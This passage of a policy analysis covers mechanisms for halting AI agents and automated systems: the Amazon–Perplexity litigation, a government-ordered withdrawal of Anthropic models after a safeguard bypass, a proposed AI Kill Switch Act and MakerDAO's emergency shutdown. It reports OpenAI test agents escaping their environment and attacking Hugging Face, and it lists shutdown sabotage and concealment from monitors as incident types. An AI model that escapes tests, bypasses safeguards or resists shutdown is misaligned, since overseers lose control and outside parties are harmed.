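To halt trading everywhere, competing platforms would have to act together, as stock exchanges do under an SEC-approved plan that binds them all.

Finding a common measure may be the hardest part. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was no market price to show that anything was wrong. A platform could count spending, messages or new sub-agents per minute, but heavy but normal use can look like a fault. The exchanges had decades of data on price movements and still had to revise their limits after 1997, 2010 and 2015. A new agent marketplace would have much less data, so it should expect false alarms and make its first halts short.

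Exchanges can also halt trading without deciding who owes what, because a separate clearing house stands between buyer and seller and completes the trades they have already made. Firms A and B have no clearing house, so a halt on their platform would leave firm B's payment unsettled.

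## Stop orders from courts and governments: Perplexity, Anthropic and the AI Kill Switch Act

Stock exchanges can halt trading between competing companies because a common plan binds them all. Without such a plan, a company that wants someone else's agent stopped can ask a court for an order, or a government may issue one itself. Both happened in the United States in 2026. The court order relied on a law against computer hacking and the government order on export controls, both of which were meant for other purposes.

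### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet. Its built-in agent, the Assistant, can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025. On 31 October, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, told Perplexity to stop using agents covertly in Amazon's store. Amazon sued four days later.

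It relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law. The federal law forbids people to access a computer without authorisation and take information from it. A victim can sue if the intrusion causes losses of at least 5,000 dollars in a year. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026), Amazon easily passed that threshold because its staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

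Part of the dispute was Amazon's claim that Perplexity disguised its agent. A browser normally sends each website a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software. Amazon alleged that Comet's agent sent the same string as Google Chrome and so looked like a human shopper. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity had declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. In its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), Amazon compared the company to an intruder who uses code instead of a lockpick. Amazon also pointed to security flaws that researchers had found in Comet. A hijacked agent logged into a customer's account could do that customer real harm.

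Perplexity replied that the customers had chosen the agent and that Amazon had no right to choose for them. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity said Amazon's real objection was that agents don't look at advertisements. Amazon earned 17.7 billion dollars from advertising in the third quarter of 2025 alone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Perplexity with Mozilla and three other organisations.

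Amazon's strongest point is that a platform can't control an agent it can't recognise. But Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents would not be welcome, so it would have immediately blocked an accurately labelled agent. Labels that help a platform stop dangerous agents also help it shut out competitors' agents. Agent makers would have less reason to hide their agents if platforms had to give a reason for each block and allow an independent review.

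### An injunction that never took effect

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the whole case. Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on 9 March 2026, after considering four questions.

| Question | Judge Chesney's answer |
|---|---|
| Is Amazon likely to win in the end? | Yes, though it was a close question. A user's permission is not enough once Amazon has withdrawn its own |
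| Would Amazon suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair? | Yes, because Perplexity had made clear that it would continue |
| Which side would the order or its absence hurt more? | Comet could still use the rest of the web, and losses from stopping unlawful conduct carry little weight |
| What does the public interest favour? | Protecting computers from unauthorised access, despite Perplexity's argument about choice and innovation |

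The first answer affects the other three. If Perplexity was breaking the law, its lost sales hardly count and the public has an interest in stopping it. Otherwise, both points largely disappear. Perplexity objected on appeal that the judge had merged separate tests into one, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026).

The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and from using or creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. Perplexity also had to destroy the customer data it had collected, including copies held by its contractors, and certify that it had complied. The judge left Perplexity in control of its own software. Courts can appoint a custodian to take charge of disputed property, but that is a much larger intervention than a ban.

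A company that wins an injunction usually has to post a bond, money that compensates the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. Perplexity asked for a bond of one billion dollars, based on its market value. The judge required no bond, because the order affected only one use of one product and Perplexity had given her too little information to estimate what it would lose.

She stayed (suspended) the order for seven days so that Perplexity could turn to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court then suspended it for the length of the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports, so the ban never took effect. The suspension mattered most for the customer data, which Perplexity would otherwise have permanently destroyed by the time the appeals court set the injunction aside on 4 August.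 An early stop order should therefore avoid irreversible steps. The judge could have had the data sealed or handed to a third party until the case was decided.

### Who answers for an agent and who can stop it

The Ninth Circuit's decision turned on who "accesses" Amazon when the Assistant shops. The opinion, which Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes, describes how the Assistant works:

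1. The user asks the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.

Perplexity argued that its computers never entered Amazon's, because Amazon sent its pages to the user's browser and the screenshots travelled separately. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a delivery address. Amazon answered that a feature taking step-by-step directions from Perplexity's servers was acting for Perplexity. The judges noted that almost no earlier case law existed on the question and sided with Perplexity. They reasoned that the users accessed Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against the company.

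The result separates legal responsibility from technical control. Perplexity could stop every copy of the Assistant at once by having its servers refuse to send instructions, but under this law the users, not Perplexity, were probably the ones accessing Amazon. Each user can stop only one copy, so a platform that had to pursue them individually would need thousands of orders to have the same effect.

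The same reasoning is more helpful in a trade between two firms. Firm B set up its buying agent and assigned the task, so firm B is the natural party to sue, whichever company supplied the software. But the ruling concerns one hacking law at an early stage of one case, and a court could decide differently under a contract or another statute.

### Contract claims and a block on Muse

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (FindLaw, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

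The case is ongoing. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the work of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The August ruling concerned what customers did with the agent, so it protects Perplexity less against that claim. On 1 December, the court removed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

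On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking the next agent, Meta's AI assistant Muse, without waiting for a court. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the product. Users who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the terms they had accepted. Constantin reports that Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords without being able to see them.

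Blocking an agent is much faster than suing, but it works only if the platform can recognise the agent. Amazon's earlier technical blocks failed to keep Comet out, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). A block also leaves the decision to one interested party. If firm A owned the platform where it sold parts, it could shut out firm B's buying agent whenever a price no longer suited it, and firm B would have to go to court to get back in.

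### What a court could do for firm B

Amazon requested an injunction on 4 November 2025 and won it 125 days later. American courts can sometimes issue temporary orders within a day, but firm B's payment sub-agent could settle every open invoice in minutes.

Firm B would also have trouble with the second of the four questions, because it stands to lose money, and courts seldom treat a loss as irreparable if the other side can pay it back. A judge would probably tell firm B to switch off its own agents and sue firm A for the 60,000 dollars. Firm B would have a stronger case if firm A were close to bankruptcy, because a later judgment might then be worth nothing.

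A bond would be easier to set for these two firms than it was for Perplexity, because the agents have a list of the open orders. If firm A earns a 20 per cent profit on its parts, stopping 100,000 dollars of orders costs it up to 20,000 dollars, plus any freight it has already paid for. Firm B could deposit that amount when it asked for the halt, and firm A would collect it if the orders turned out to be valid. The deposit would discourage firm B from inventing a malfunction and give firm A less reason to fight a genuine halt.

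### Anthropic withdraws two models

A government can act much faster than a court. On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model. Safeguards diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a version with some of the safeguards lifted, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure.

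Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Perez reports that the company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

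The government was acting on a demonstration that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company raised several objections:

- The bypass was narrow. It amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.
- The flaws it had found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too.
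- Nobody had shown Anthropic a bypass that had led to harm.
- Every developer's safeguards can probably be bypassed in some way, so the same standard would stop nearly all new models.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It had an obvious commercial interest in this argument. Outsiders can't assess the government's side, because the directive is unpublished and the government disclosed no specific security finding. But the last objection is serious whatever the evidence in this case. If every model meets the trigger, officials can't use it to decide which one to stop. A competitor could also get a rival's product withdrawn by finding a bypass and reporting it.

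Access returned in stages. The government loosened the restrictions on Mythos in late June. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a program that screens requests) to block the bypass that had prompted the order, and made Fable available worldwide again on 1 July. Perez considers this a structured reopening, which existing stop provisions almost entirely neglect. The reopening also suggests that a narrower remedy was possible, though it doesn't prove that the bypass was harmless while the model was still available.

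### Competitors that depend on one model

The order named one supplier, but it stopped work at every customer whose agents ran on either model. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Many of its business customers would have been competitors, and none of them had done anything to prompt the halt.

If firm A's and firm B's agents had all run on Fable, both sides would have stopped on the same evening, with firm B's payment still unsettled. If only firm B had used Fable, it would have had no time to cancel orders or warn its supplier, and the government would have changed the balance between the two firms without knowing about either of them.

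The effect on a whole market could be larger. If 40 of 100 parts sellers had used Fable, the other 60 could have taken their customers during the 19 days before Fable returned worldwide. Anthropic's other models stayed available, but only sellers that had already tested their agents on another model could have switched safely that night. Trading partners could agree in advance which backup model each will use, and that unconfirmed orders will lapse if a supplier withdraws a model.

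A more precise order would also have hurt fewer people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept serving American customers. But collecting every user's nationality is intrusive, and foreign firms would still have lost the model while their American competitors kept it.

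### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American statute specifies when the government may stop an AI system. An executive order of June 2026 recognised the risks of advanced models and agents, but Perez notes that it did not specify who may order a halt. H.R. 9917, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency. Congress had not enacted the bill when Perez's paper appeared in October.

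The US House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover any company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers that technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary would revise these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report any covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

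The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least 100 million dollars of damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, where the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

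Only the second requires actual harm. The Secretary could therefore act against an agent that had disabled its monitoring before it hurt anyone.

The table compares an emergency order under the bill with the June directive.

| | June 2026 directive | Order under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
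| What must have happened | A demonstrated bypass of safeguards | A covered incident |
| How far the order reaches | All foreign nationals | Proportionate action, from suspending one account to shutting the system down |
| Explanation | No specific finding disclosed | Report to Congress on the incident and the grounds |
| Review | No published procedure | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeal to a federal court within 60 days |
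| Restart | In stages, after a new safeguard | No procedure |

The bill would probably not have authorised the June directive. When a user tricks a model into helping find software flaws, the model is doing what the user wants, and nobody claimed that Fable had hidden anything or resisted a shutdown. But the bill does not change export-control law, so the government could still have used that law and avoided the bill's new limits.

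The bill also asks the Secretary to consider requiring graded measures when credible evidence suggests an incident may be coming. These include slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. Moving the work would help customers most, because their agents could keep running. However, these measures are only options for a future regulation. The emergency power begins only once an incident has occurred, and its list of actions does not include moving work to a backup.

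A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then check. The company could petition for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so a company could wait a week and get no reply. Defying the order for that week could cost it up to 20 million dollars a day, or 140 million in total, which is 28 per cent of the yearly AI revenue of the smallest company covered. Lesser violations would carry penalties of up to 2 million dollars a day.

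Those penalties would make most companies obey an order before contesting it. That is reasonable in an emergency, but it makes the lack of a restart procedure a serious problem. The bill does not specify what a company must prove to get an order lifted, or provide compensation for customers if the order was a mistake.

### Would the bill have covered the attack on Hugging Face?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing that uses adversarial methods in a controlled environment to find a system's flaws, but it doesn't define "other structured testing".

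OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied because its agents were still in test runs it had set up. The government could answer that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had escaped, and that Hugging Face's computers were never part of the test. The government's reading fits the purpose of the bill better, since Hugging Face needed the same protection whatever OpenAI was trying to measure, but a judge could accept either. The drafters probably didn't have such a case in mind, since the draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public. They could remove the ambiguity by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches computers outside the test.

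The bill may also not cover unreleased models. It applies to companies that make their technology available to others, and most of the activity came from a research model. OpenAI would presumably qualify because it sells other models, but a narrow reading could still exclude the research model.

If the bill had applied, the duty to report might have helped more than the power to stop. An OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission on 26 May. If that had counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due by 10 June, a month before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. If the deadline had instead run from the alert of 27 June, it would have fallen on 12 July, a day too late. But the testing exclusion covers these early warnings most clearly, because the agents had not yet attacked an outside company.

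The emergency power would have added little. Until 20 July nobody knew whose agents they were, so the Secretary would not have known whom to order to stop them. Once OpenAI knew, it shut its models down itself. The power would matter more if an owner refused to shut its agents down. Even then, Hugging Face could only have asked the Secretary to act, since the bill gives victims no right to demand an order.

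### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let a minister give regulated operators binding directions on national security grounds. A direction to a data centre could halt agents even if an AI company refused to cooperate, but it could also disrupt hundreds of unrelated customers who use the same site. The minister would also have to know where the agents were running, and their owner might be able to move them to another country.

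The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on the companies that make and use a system. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign trained people with the authority to oversee them. An organisation that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

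Together the two articles provide for a stop button and give someone a duty to press it, which is more than the American bill requires of ordinary business users. But they cover only high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, so an agent that buys machine parts would normally fall outside them. Even for a high-risk system, the duty extends only to the organisation's own use. If firm B had to suspend its agent under Article 26, firm A would have no matching duty to stop sending parts.

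The Act is already law, but most of these duties were not due to apply until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez has tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that do harm. The second version of the paper, from October 2026, covers about 1,400 reported incidents. Two language models from different companies separately classified each incident under a protocol Perez fixed beforehand. They found no stop at all in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, leaving roughly 240 with some kind of stop.

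Setting the protocol first made it harder to adjust the categories to suit the argument, and the second model provided some check on the first. But language models learn from similar material, so both could misread a report in the same way. A better stop button wouldn't necessarily have prevented four harms in five, because some harms are over at once, such as a false statement by a chatbot. The figure also makes stopping look rarer than it is. News reports may leave out that someone later switched the system off, and the collection includes only harms, so it misses cases in which a person stopped a system before anything went wrong.

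The breakdown by type of harm is more useful for deciding what to fix. Perez looked at cases where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, and asked what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal authority or an institution to exercise it, while for physical harms and agents it was mostly the technical ability to stop the system. Amazon's experience with Comet shows that a company can lack both, since its technical blocks failed and then its injunction did too.

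Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and other instruments on AI from the United States, the European Union, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when they may start again. Two firms that want rules on these points have to write them into their own contract or software.

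## A wind-down written in code: MakerDAO's emergency shutdown

The software of MakerDAO, a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain, included rules for who could stop the system, what happened to half-finished business and who got paid in what order. The system consisted of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and carry out a set action when a specified event occurs.

A borrower locked cryptocurrency as collateral in a vault, an account that the code controlled. In return, the borrower received newly created Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. To get the collateral back, the borrower had to return the Dai and pay a fee. The collateral had to be worth more than the loan, and if its price fell too far, the code put it up for auction. Holders of another token, MKR, voted on the fees and other rules, with one vote per token.

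Borrowers and Dai holders were mostly strangers to each other, and in a shutdown their interests conflicted. They shared one pool of collateral, so Dai holders couldn't claim any ether (Ethereum's currency) that went back to a borrower.

### Who could start a shutdown

MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)* explains that MKR holders could start a shutdown by a vote or by depositing 50,000 MKR in a contract called the Emergency Shutdown Module, which immediately destroyed the tokens. Voters could also appoint "emergency oracles," each of which could trigger a shutdown alone, according to MakerDAO's *A Guide to Single-Collateral Dai (Sai) Shutdown* (2020).

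The deposit allowed a minority to stop the system if the majority threatened it. The Block's *MakerDAO proposes new security feature to prevent losing all its collateral* reports developer Micah Zoltu's warning that anyone with about 52,000 MKR could vote to transfer all the collateral to themselves. The system then held $340 million in ether. MakerDAO proposed a 24-hour delay between a vote and its effect, to give other holders time to shut the system down before they lost the collateral.

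Depositors didn't have to show evidence of an emergency, but they had to give up their tokens for good. If firm B could halt its trade with firm A on the same terms, it would lose its stake even when the malfunction was real. A refundable deposit would be fairer, but someone would have to judge whether to refund it.

### The shutdown step by step

MakerDAO's *End*, the documentation for the settlement contract, describes the procedure:

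1. The code blocks new deposits and loans, stops interest on savings, and prevents voters from changing rules that could affect the settlement.
2. It records a final price for each type of collateral, using the latest price feed.
3. Auctions of borrowers' collateral finish or end early. In these auctions, bidders first offer rising amounts of Dai for the whole lot. Once a bid covers the debt, they compete by accepting less collateral, and the borrower keeps the rest. An auction that has reached this later stage continues to its end. Anyone can cancel an auction that hasn't, which refunds the bidder and puts the collateral and the debt back in the borrower's vault.
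4. The code cancels each borrower's debt and takes collateral worth the same amount at the final price. If the vault contains less than that, it takes everything.
5. Borrowers withdraw whatever is left in their vaults.
6. After a waiting period, the code fixes the total amount of Dai outstanding and works out how much collateral each Dai can claim.
7. Dai holders exchange their Dai for that collateral.

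The rule for auctions could also work for unfinished orders between agents. Firms A and B could agree to complete any order that firm A has already shipped and cancel the rest.

Someone has to send the instructions for each step of the procedure. MakerDAO expected traders known as keepers to do much of this work for profit, and to buy Dai from small holders who didn't know how to claim. It also expected large amounts of Dai to remain unclaimed.

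The waiting period must be long enough for people to cancel the remaining auctions and settle every vault with too little collateral. MakerDAO's documentation suggests five minutes could be enough, though a congested network would need longer. If the period is too short, the code may fix the total before the auctions end and calculate the wrong payout. If it is too long, Dai holders wait unnecessarily for their money. In March 2022 the period was three days, according to MakerDAO's *Mitigate Post-Shutdown Flash Loan Vulnerability* (2022).

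### A payout with too little collateral

Suppose the code fixes the price of ether at 200 dollars. Ana owes 100 Dai and has locked up 1 ether. Ben also owes 100 Dai, but the 0.4 ether in his vault is worth only 80 dollars because the price fell before an auction could begin.

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 100 Dai | 100 Dai | 200 Dai |
| Collateral in the vault | 1 ether | 0.4 ether | 1.4 ether |
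| Collateral needed to cover the debt | 0.5 ether | 0.5 ether | 1 ether |
| Collateral the code takes | 0.5 ether | 0.4 ether | 0.9 ether |
| Collateral the borrower gets back | 0.5 ether | None | 0.5 ether |

The 0.9 ether has to cover 200 Dai, so each Dai receives 0.0045 ether, worth 90 cents.

Fees that the system has earned can make up a shortfall. If the system held 20 of the 200 Dai, the code would cancel them and divide the 0.9 ether among the remaining 180. Each Dai would be worth 0.005 ether, or a full dollar.

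The payout is fixed in ether, not dollars. If ether fell to 150 dollars during the waiting period, 0.0045 ether would be worth only 67.5 cents. Dai holders are then exposed to the price risk they hold Dai to avoid, whereas Ana accepted that risk when she chose to own ether.

Holders receive the same payout per Dai whether they claim first or last, so they have no reason to rush once the shutdown has begun. Before it begins, a holder who expects a payout of 90 cents per Dai would sell for 95. An expected shutdown can therefore set off sales before it starts, as an expected circuit breaker can on a stock exchange.

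### Why borrowers came before Dai holders

MakerDAO could have taken another 0.1 ether from Ana's vault to cover Ben's shortfall. Dai holders would then have received a full dollar for each dai, and Ana would have got back 0.4 ether instead of 0.5. MakerDAO decided against this for three reasons. Careful borrowers didn't pay for careless ones while the system was running, and MakerDAO wanted the same rule in a shutdown. This protection would also give borrowers a reason to keep plenty of collateral in their vaults even when a shutdown looked likely, and they might accept higher fees in return for it.

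The most persuasive of these reasons is the incentive to keep collateral in the system. If Ana expected to have to cover Ben's shortfall, she could buy 100 Dai, repay her loan and withdraw all her ether before the shutdown. Only Ben's 0.4 ether would then back the other 100 Dai, leaving 80 cents for each. Dai holders are better off if Ana's collateral is protected and she leaves it in the system.

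Dai holders had no say over which loans backed their tokens. While the system was running, it could cover bad debts by creating and selling new MKR, so the loss fell on MKR holders, who had set the rules. In a shutdown, the loss fell on Dai holders instead, because MKR might by then be worthless.

### The shutdown of May 2020

MakerDAO has carried out one real shutdown, of an older system that accepted only ether as collateral and whose token was later renamed Sai. The replacement system, which accepted several kinds of collateral, had been running since November 2019.

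MKR holders voted to close the old system in a poll that ended on 6 April 2020. During the grace period that followed, borrowers paid no fees and could move their loans to the new system. The grace period ended at 16:00 UTC on 12 May, and The Block's *MakerDAO shuts down the Single-Collateral DAI system* (2020) reported the shutdown that day. People who still held Sai could exchange it for ether on a dedicated website, according to The Cryptonomist's *Single Collateral Dai (SAI) migration successfully completed* (2020).

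The older code paid people in a different order. Sai holders could claim their ether immediately, while borrowers had to wait six hours and might take a loss.

The shutdown is good evidence that code can wind down a working loan market and pay out what it holds. But it took place under easy conditions, with weeks of notice, a single type of collateral and a new system ready to take over. Nobody was attacking the old system or trying to delay the settlement. The shutdown also didn't test the later procedure, which has a different order of payment.

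MakerDAO later found flaws in the newer system that would have mattered only after a shutdown. In March 2022 it dealt with one in a feature for instant loans, which an attacker could have exploited after the three-day waiting period. A year later, MakerDAO's *Emergency Spell for Emergency Shutdown Governance Vulnerability* (2023) proposed closing a gap that would have left voters with authority over some contracts after a shutdown. Such flaws are easy to miss in code that rarely or never runs, as Knight Capital found when its old trading program started up again. Firms that write a wind-down for their agents should rehearse it on test accounts, and do so again whenever the main software changes.

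### Forcing a shutdown for profit

A large MKR holder could use the module to attack MakerDAO. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, a 2022 analysis by a forum member called AstronautThis, works through an example. The attacker borrows 110,000 MKR and sells them at 1,500 dollars each, then deposits enough other MKR in the module to force a shutdown. If the price falls to 75 dollars, the attacker can buy back the borrowed tokens and keep the difference of 156.75 million dollars. The attack costs the value of the deposited MKR, which the module destroys.

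MakerDAO raised the required deposit over time. Its *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting* (May 2022) proposed an increase from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR. The table applies the 2022 prices to both levels and to the original 50,000 MKR.

| MKR required | Cost of the destroyed tokens | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $75 million | Gain of $81.75 million |
| 100,000 | $150 million | Gain of $6.75 million |
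| 150,000 | $225 million | Loss of $68.25 million |

At 150,000 MKR the attack loses money, but that deters only attackers who want a profit. According to the analysis, a government might not care about the cost. The analysis leaves out what an attacker could earn by betting against ether or Dai at the same time.

A high threshold also makes the module harder to use in a real emergency. Reaching 150,000 MKR would have taken the combined holdings of the ten largest individual wallets. An honest holder who discovers a serious flaw can either sell 1,000 MKR for 1.5 million dollars or deposit them and get nothing back. A successful shutdown benefits everyone, but only the depositors pay for it. Voters might later choose to repay them, but nobody can promise that.

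Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* warns that if deposits arrive slowly, voters can see them and disable the module before they reach the threshold. The early depositors then lose their tokens without triggering a shutdown. *A new defence against governance attacks* adds that many large holders keep their MKR with custody firms and might not be able to withdraw it within the 48 hours then available.

That paper proposes a milder remedy. Holders would lock up their tokens for, say, a month instead of destroying them, and once they had locked up enough, anyone could cancel pending votes for a week. This would give people time to find out whether an attack was real. If it was a false alarm, the majority could return the tokens early. A hostile minority could still use that week to delay an urgent repair. But a temporary halt is easier to reverse than a complete wind-down, so it makes sense to require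 a smaller stake for it.

### What Sky has kept

AstronautThis concluded that MakerDAO should consider disabling the module. *Forum at a Glance* (nothsa, alec and artem_gordon, 2022) summarised the resulting discussion and noted that, with the module disabled, a shutdown would be subject to the 48-hour delay.

MakerDAO, now called Sky, has since disabled the emergency shutdown. It changed its name in 2024 (The Block, *Sky community mulls final proposal to replace MKR with SKY*, 2025). In May 2025, Sky (2025) proposed setting the number of MKR needed for a shutdown to infinity. This step was part of a change of voting tokens, which Sky's *Upgrade Timeline* lists as complete, with a launch date of 19 May.

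Sky disabled the module as one of several steps in replacing MKR with a new voting token, SKY, and gave no separate reason for doing so. A trigger that worked by destroying MKR no longer suited the system. The objections from 2022 may have influenced the decision, but the proposal didn't mention them.

The settlement code is still there. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Chief Migration Smart Contracts* (2025), an audit for Sky, found the code's future use "unclear" and suggested that voters might one day start a shutdown themselves. The auditors didn't assess the economic effects of disabling the module. The original design also survives in a copy, the dollar-linked token USDD, which has both the module and the settlement code, according to ChainSecurity's *DecentralizedUSD USDDOnEthereumAndBSC Audit*.

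Sky now has narrower emergency tools. The May 2025 package included a contract that lets voters cancel a decision during the 48-hour delay. ChainSecurity's *Sky DSSEmergencySpells Audit* covers ready-made votes that can stop a single part of the system, such as its auctions, without the usual wait. These tools are quicker and less disruptive than a full shutdown, but they depend on the voters. If an attacker controls the vote, a minority can no longer close the system and return the collateral.

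### When the final price is wrong

A wrong price in the second step distorts every payment that follows. In the example, Ana and Ben together have 1.4 ether and owe 200 Dai. The table shows what happens if the true price of ether is 200 dollars but the code records 100 or 400 dollars.

| Recorded price | Ana gets back | Ben gets back | Left for Dai holders | True value per Dai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
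| $100 | None | None | 1.4 ether | $1.40 |
| $200 | 0.5 ether | None | 0.9 ether | $0.90 |
| $400 | 0.75 ether | 0.15 ether | 0.5 ether | $0.50 |

An attacker who could push the recorded price down would buy Dai beforehand and collect 1.40 dollars for each, while one who could push it up would gain as a borrower.

The system delayed new prices so that people could catch errors, but MakerDAO did not think a shutdown could protect it from a corrupted price feed. A false price would pass through the delay in about 30 minutes, while a shutdown took more than an hour. The code would therefore use the false price when it set the final one, unless someone repaired the feed first.

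For firms A and B, the delivery record would play the same role as the price feed. Suppose a smart contract holds firm B's 60,000 dollars and a halt arrives when firm A has delivered parts worth 45,000. The code should pay firm A 45,000 dollars and return 15,000 to firm B. But if firm A controls the record and falsely reports full delivery, the code would apply the agreed rule correctly and still pay firm A the full 60,000. The firms would need a record from someone independent, such as the haulier, and time to challenge it before payment.

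### Claims that the code can't reach

MakerDAO's settlement works because the code already holds the collateral, but the code can't collect anything else. Ben borrowed 100 Dai, and the settlement took his ether, which was worth 80 dollars. If he spent the Dai at full value, he comes out 20 dollars ahead, and the Dai holders bear the loss. A court might order a borrower to pay the difference, but the code has no record of Ben's identity and controls none of his assets outside the vault.

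Dai on another blockchain could also reduce what holders received in a shutdown. MakerDAO let people move Dai through a bridge, a service that connects two networks, and the main system sometimes created Dai before the matching tokens arrived. ChainSecurity's *MakerDAO DSSCure Audit* explains that this exchange can't be completed during a shutdown, so the code has to subtract the stranded Dai from the total. If the code counted 20 stranded Dai on top of the 200 in the example, it would divide 0.9 ether by 220. Each holder would get about 82 cents per Dai instead of 90, and nobody could claim the remaining ether.

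Some of the later collateral represented loans or property outside the blockchain. The code could distribute tokens for those assets, but people would still have to sell the property or collect the loans. Similarly, in the parts trade, code can release money from escrow but can't determine whether the parts firm A sent are defective.

### Hector DAO goes to court

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that manages shared money through smart contracts and members' votes. Bruce, Odinet and Tosato (2026), in *Bankrupt Crypto Organizations*, count more than 20,000 DAOs, with over $20 billion in assets, and find that most have no plan for financial trouble.

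Hector DAO suffered sharp market swings and several damaging hacks. Some of its stakeholders then sued its managers, accusing them of breaking contracts, failing in their duties and taking property that wasn't theirs. In June 2024 Hector DAO went into receivership, in which an appointed outsider takes charge of an organisation's property. It also filed in New Jersey under chapter 15, the part of American bankruptcy law that deals with foreign insolvency cases. The filing was partly meant to hold off lawsuits.

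MakerDAO's code had no equivalent to the protections a bankruptcy court can provide. A court can impose a stay, which temporarily bars creditors from suing or collecting their debts. It can also reverse some payments made before the bankruptcy and bind every creditor to one plan, including those who object. A smart contract can apply its rules only to the assets it controls, and people who never agreed to those rules can still sue.

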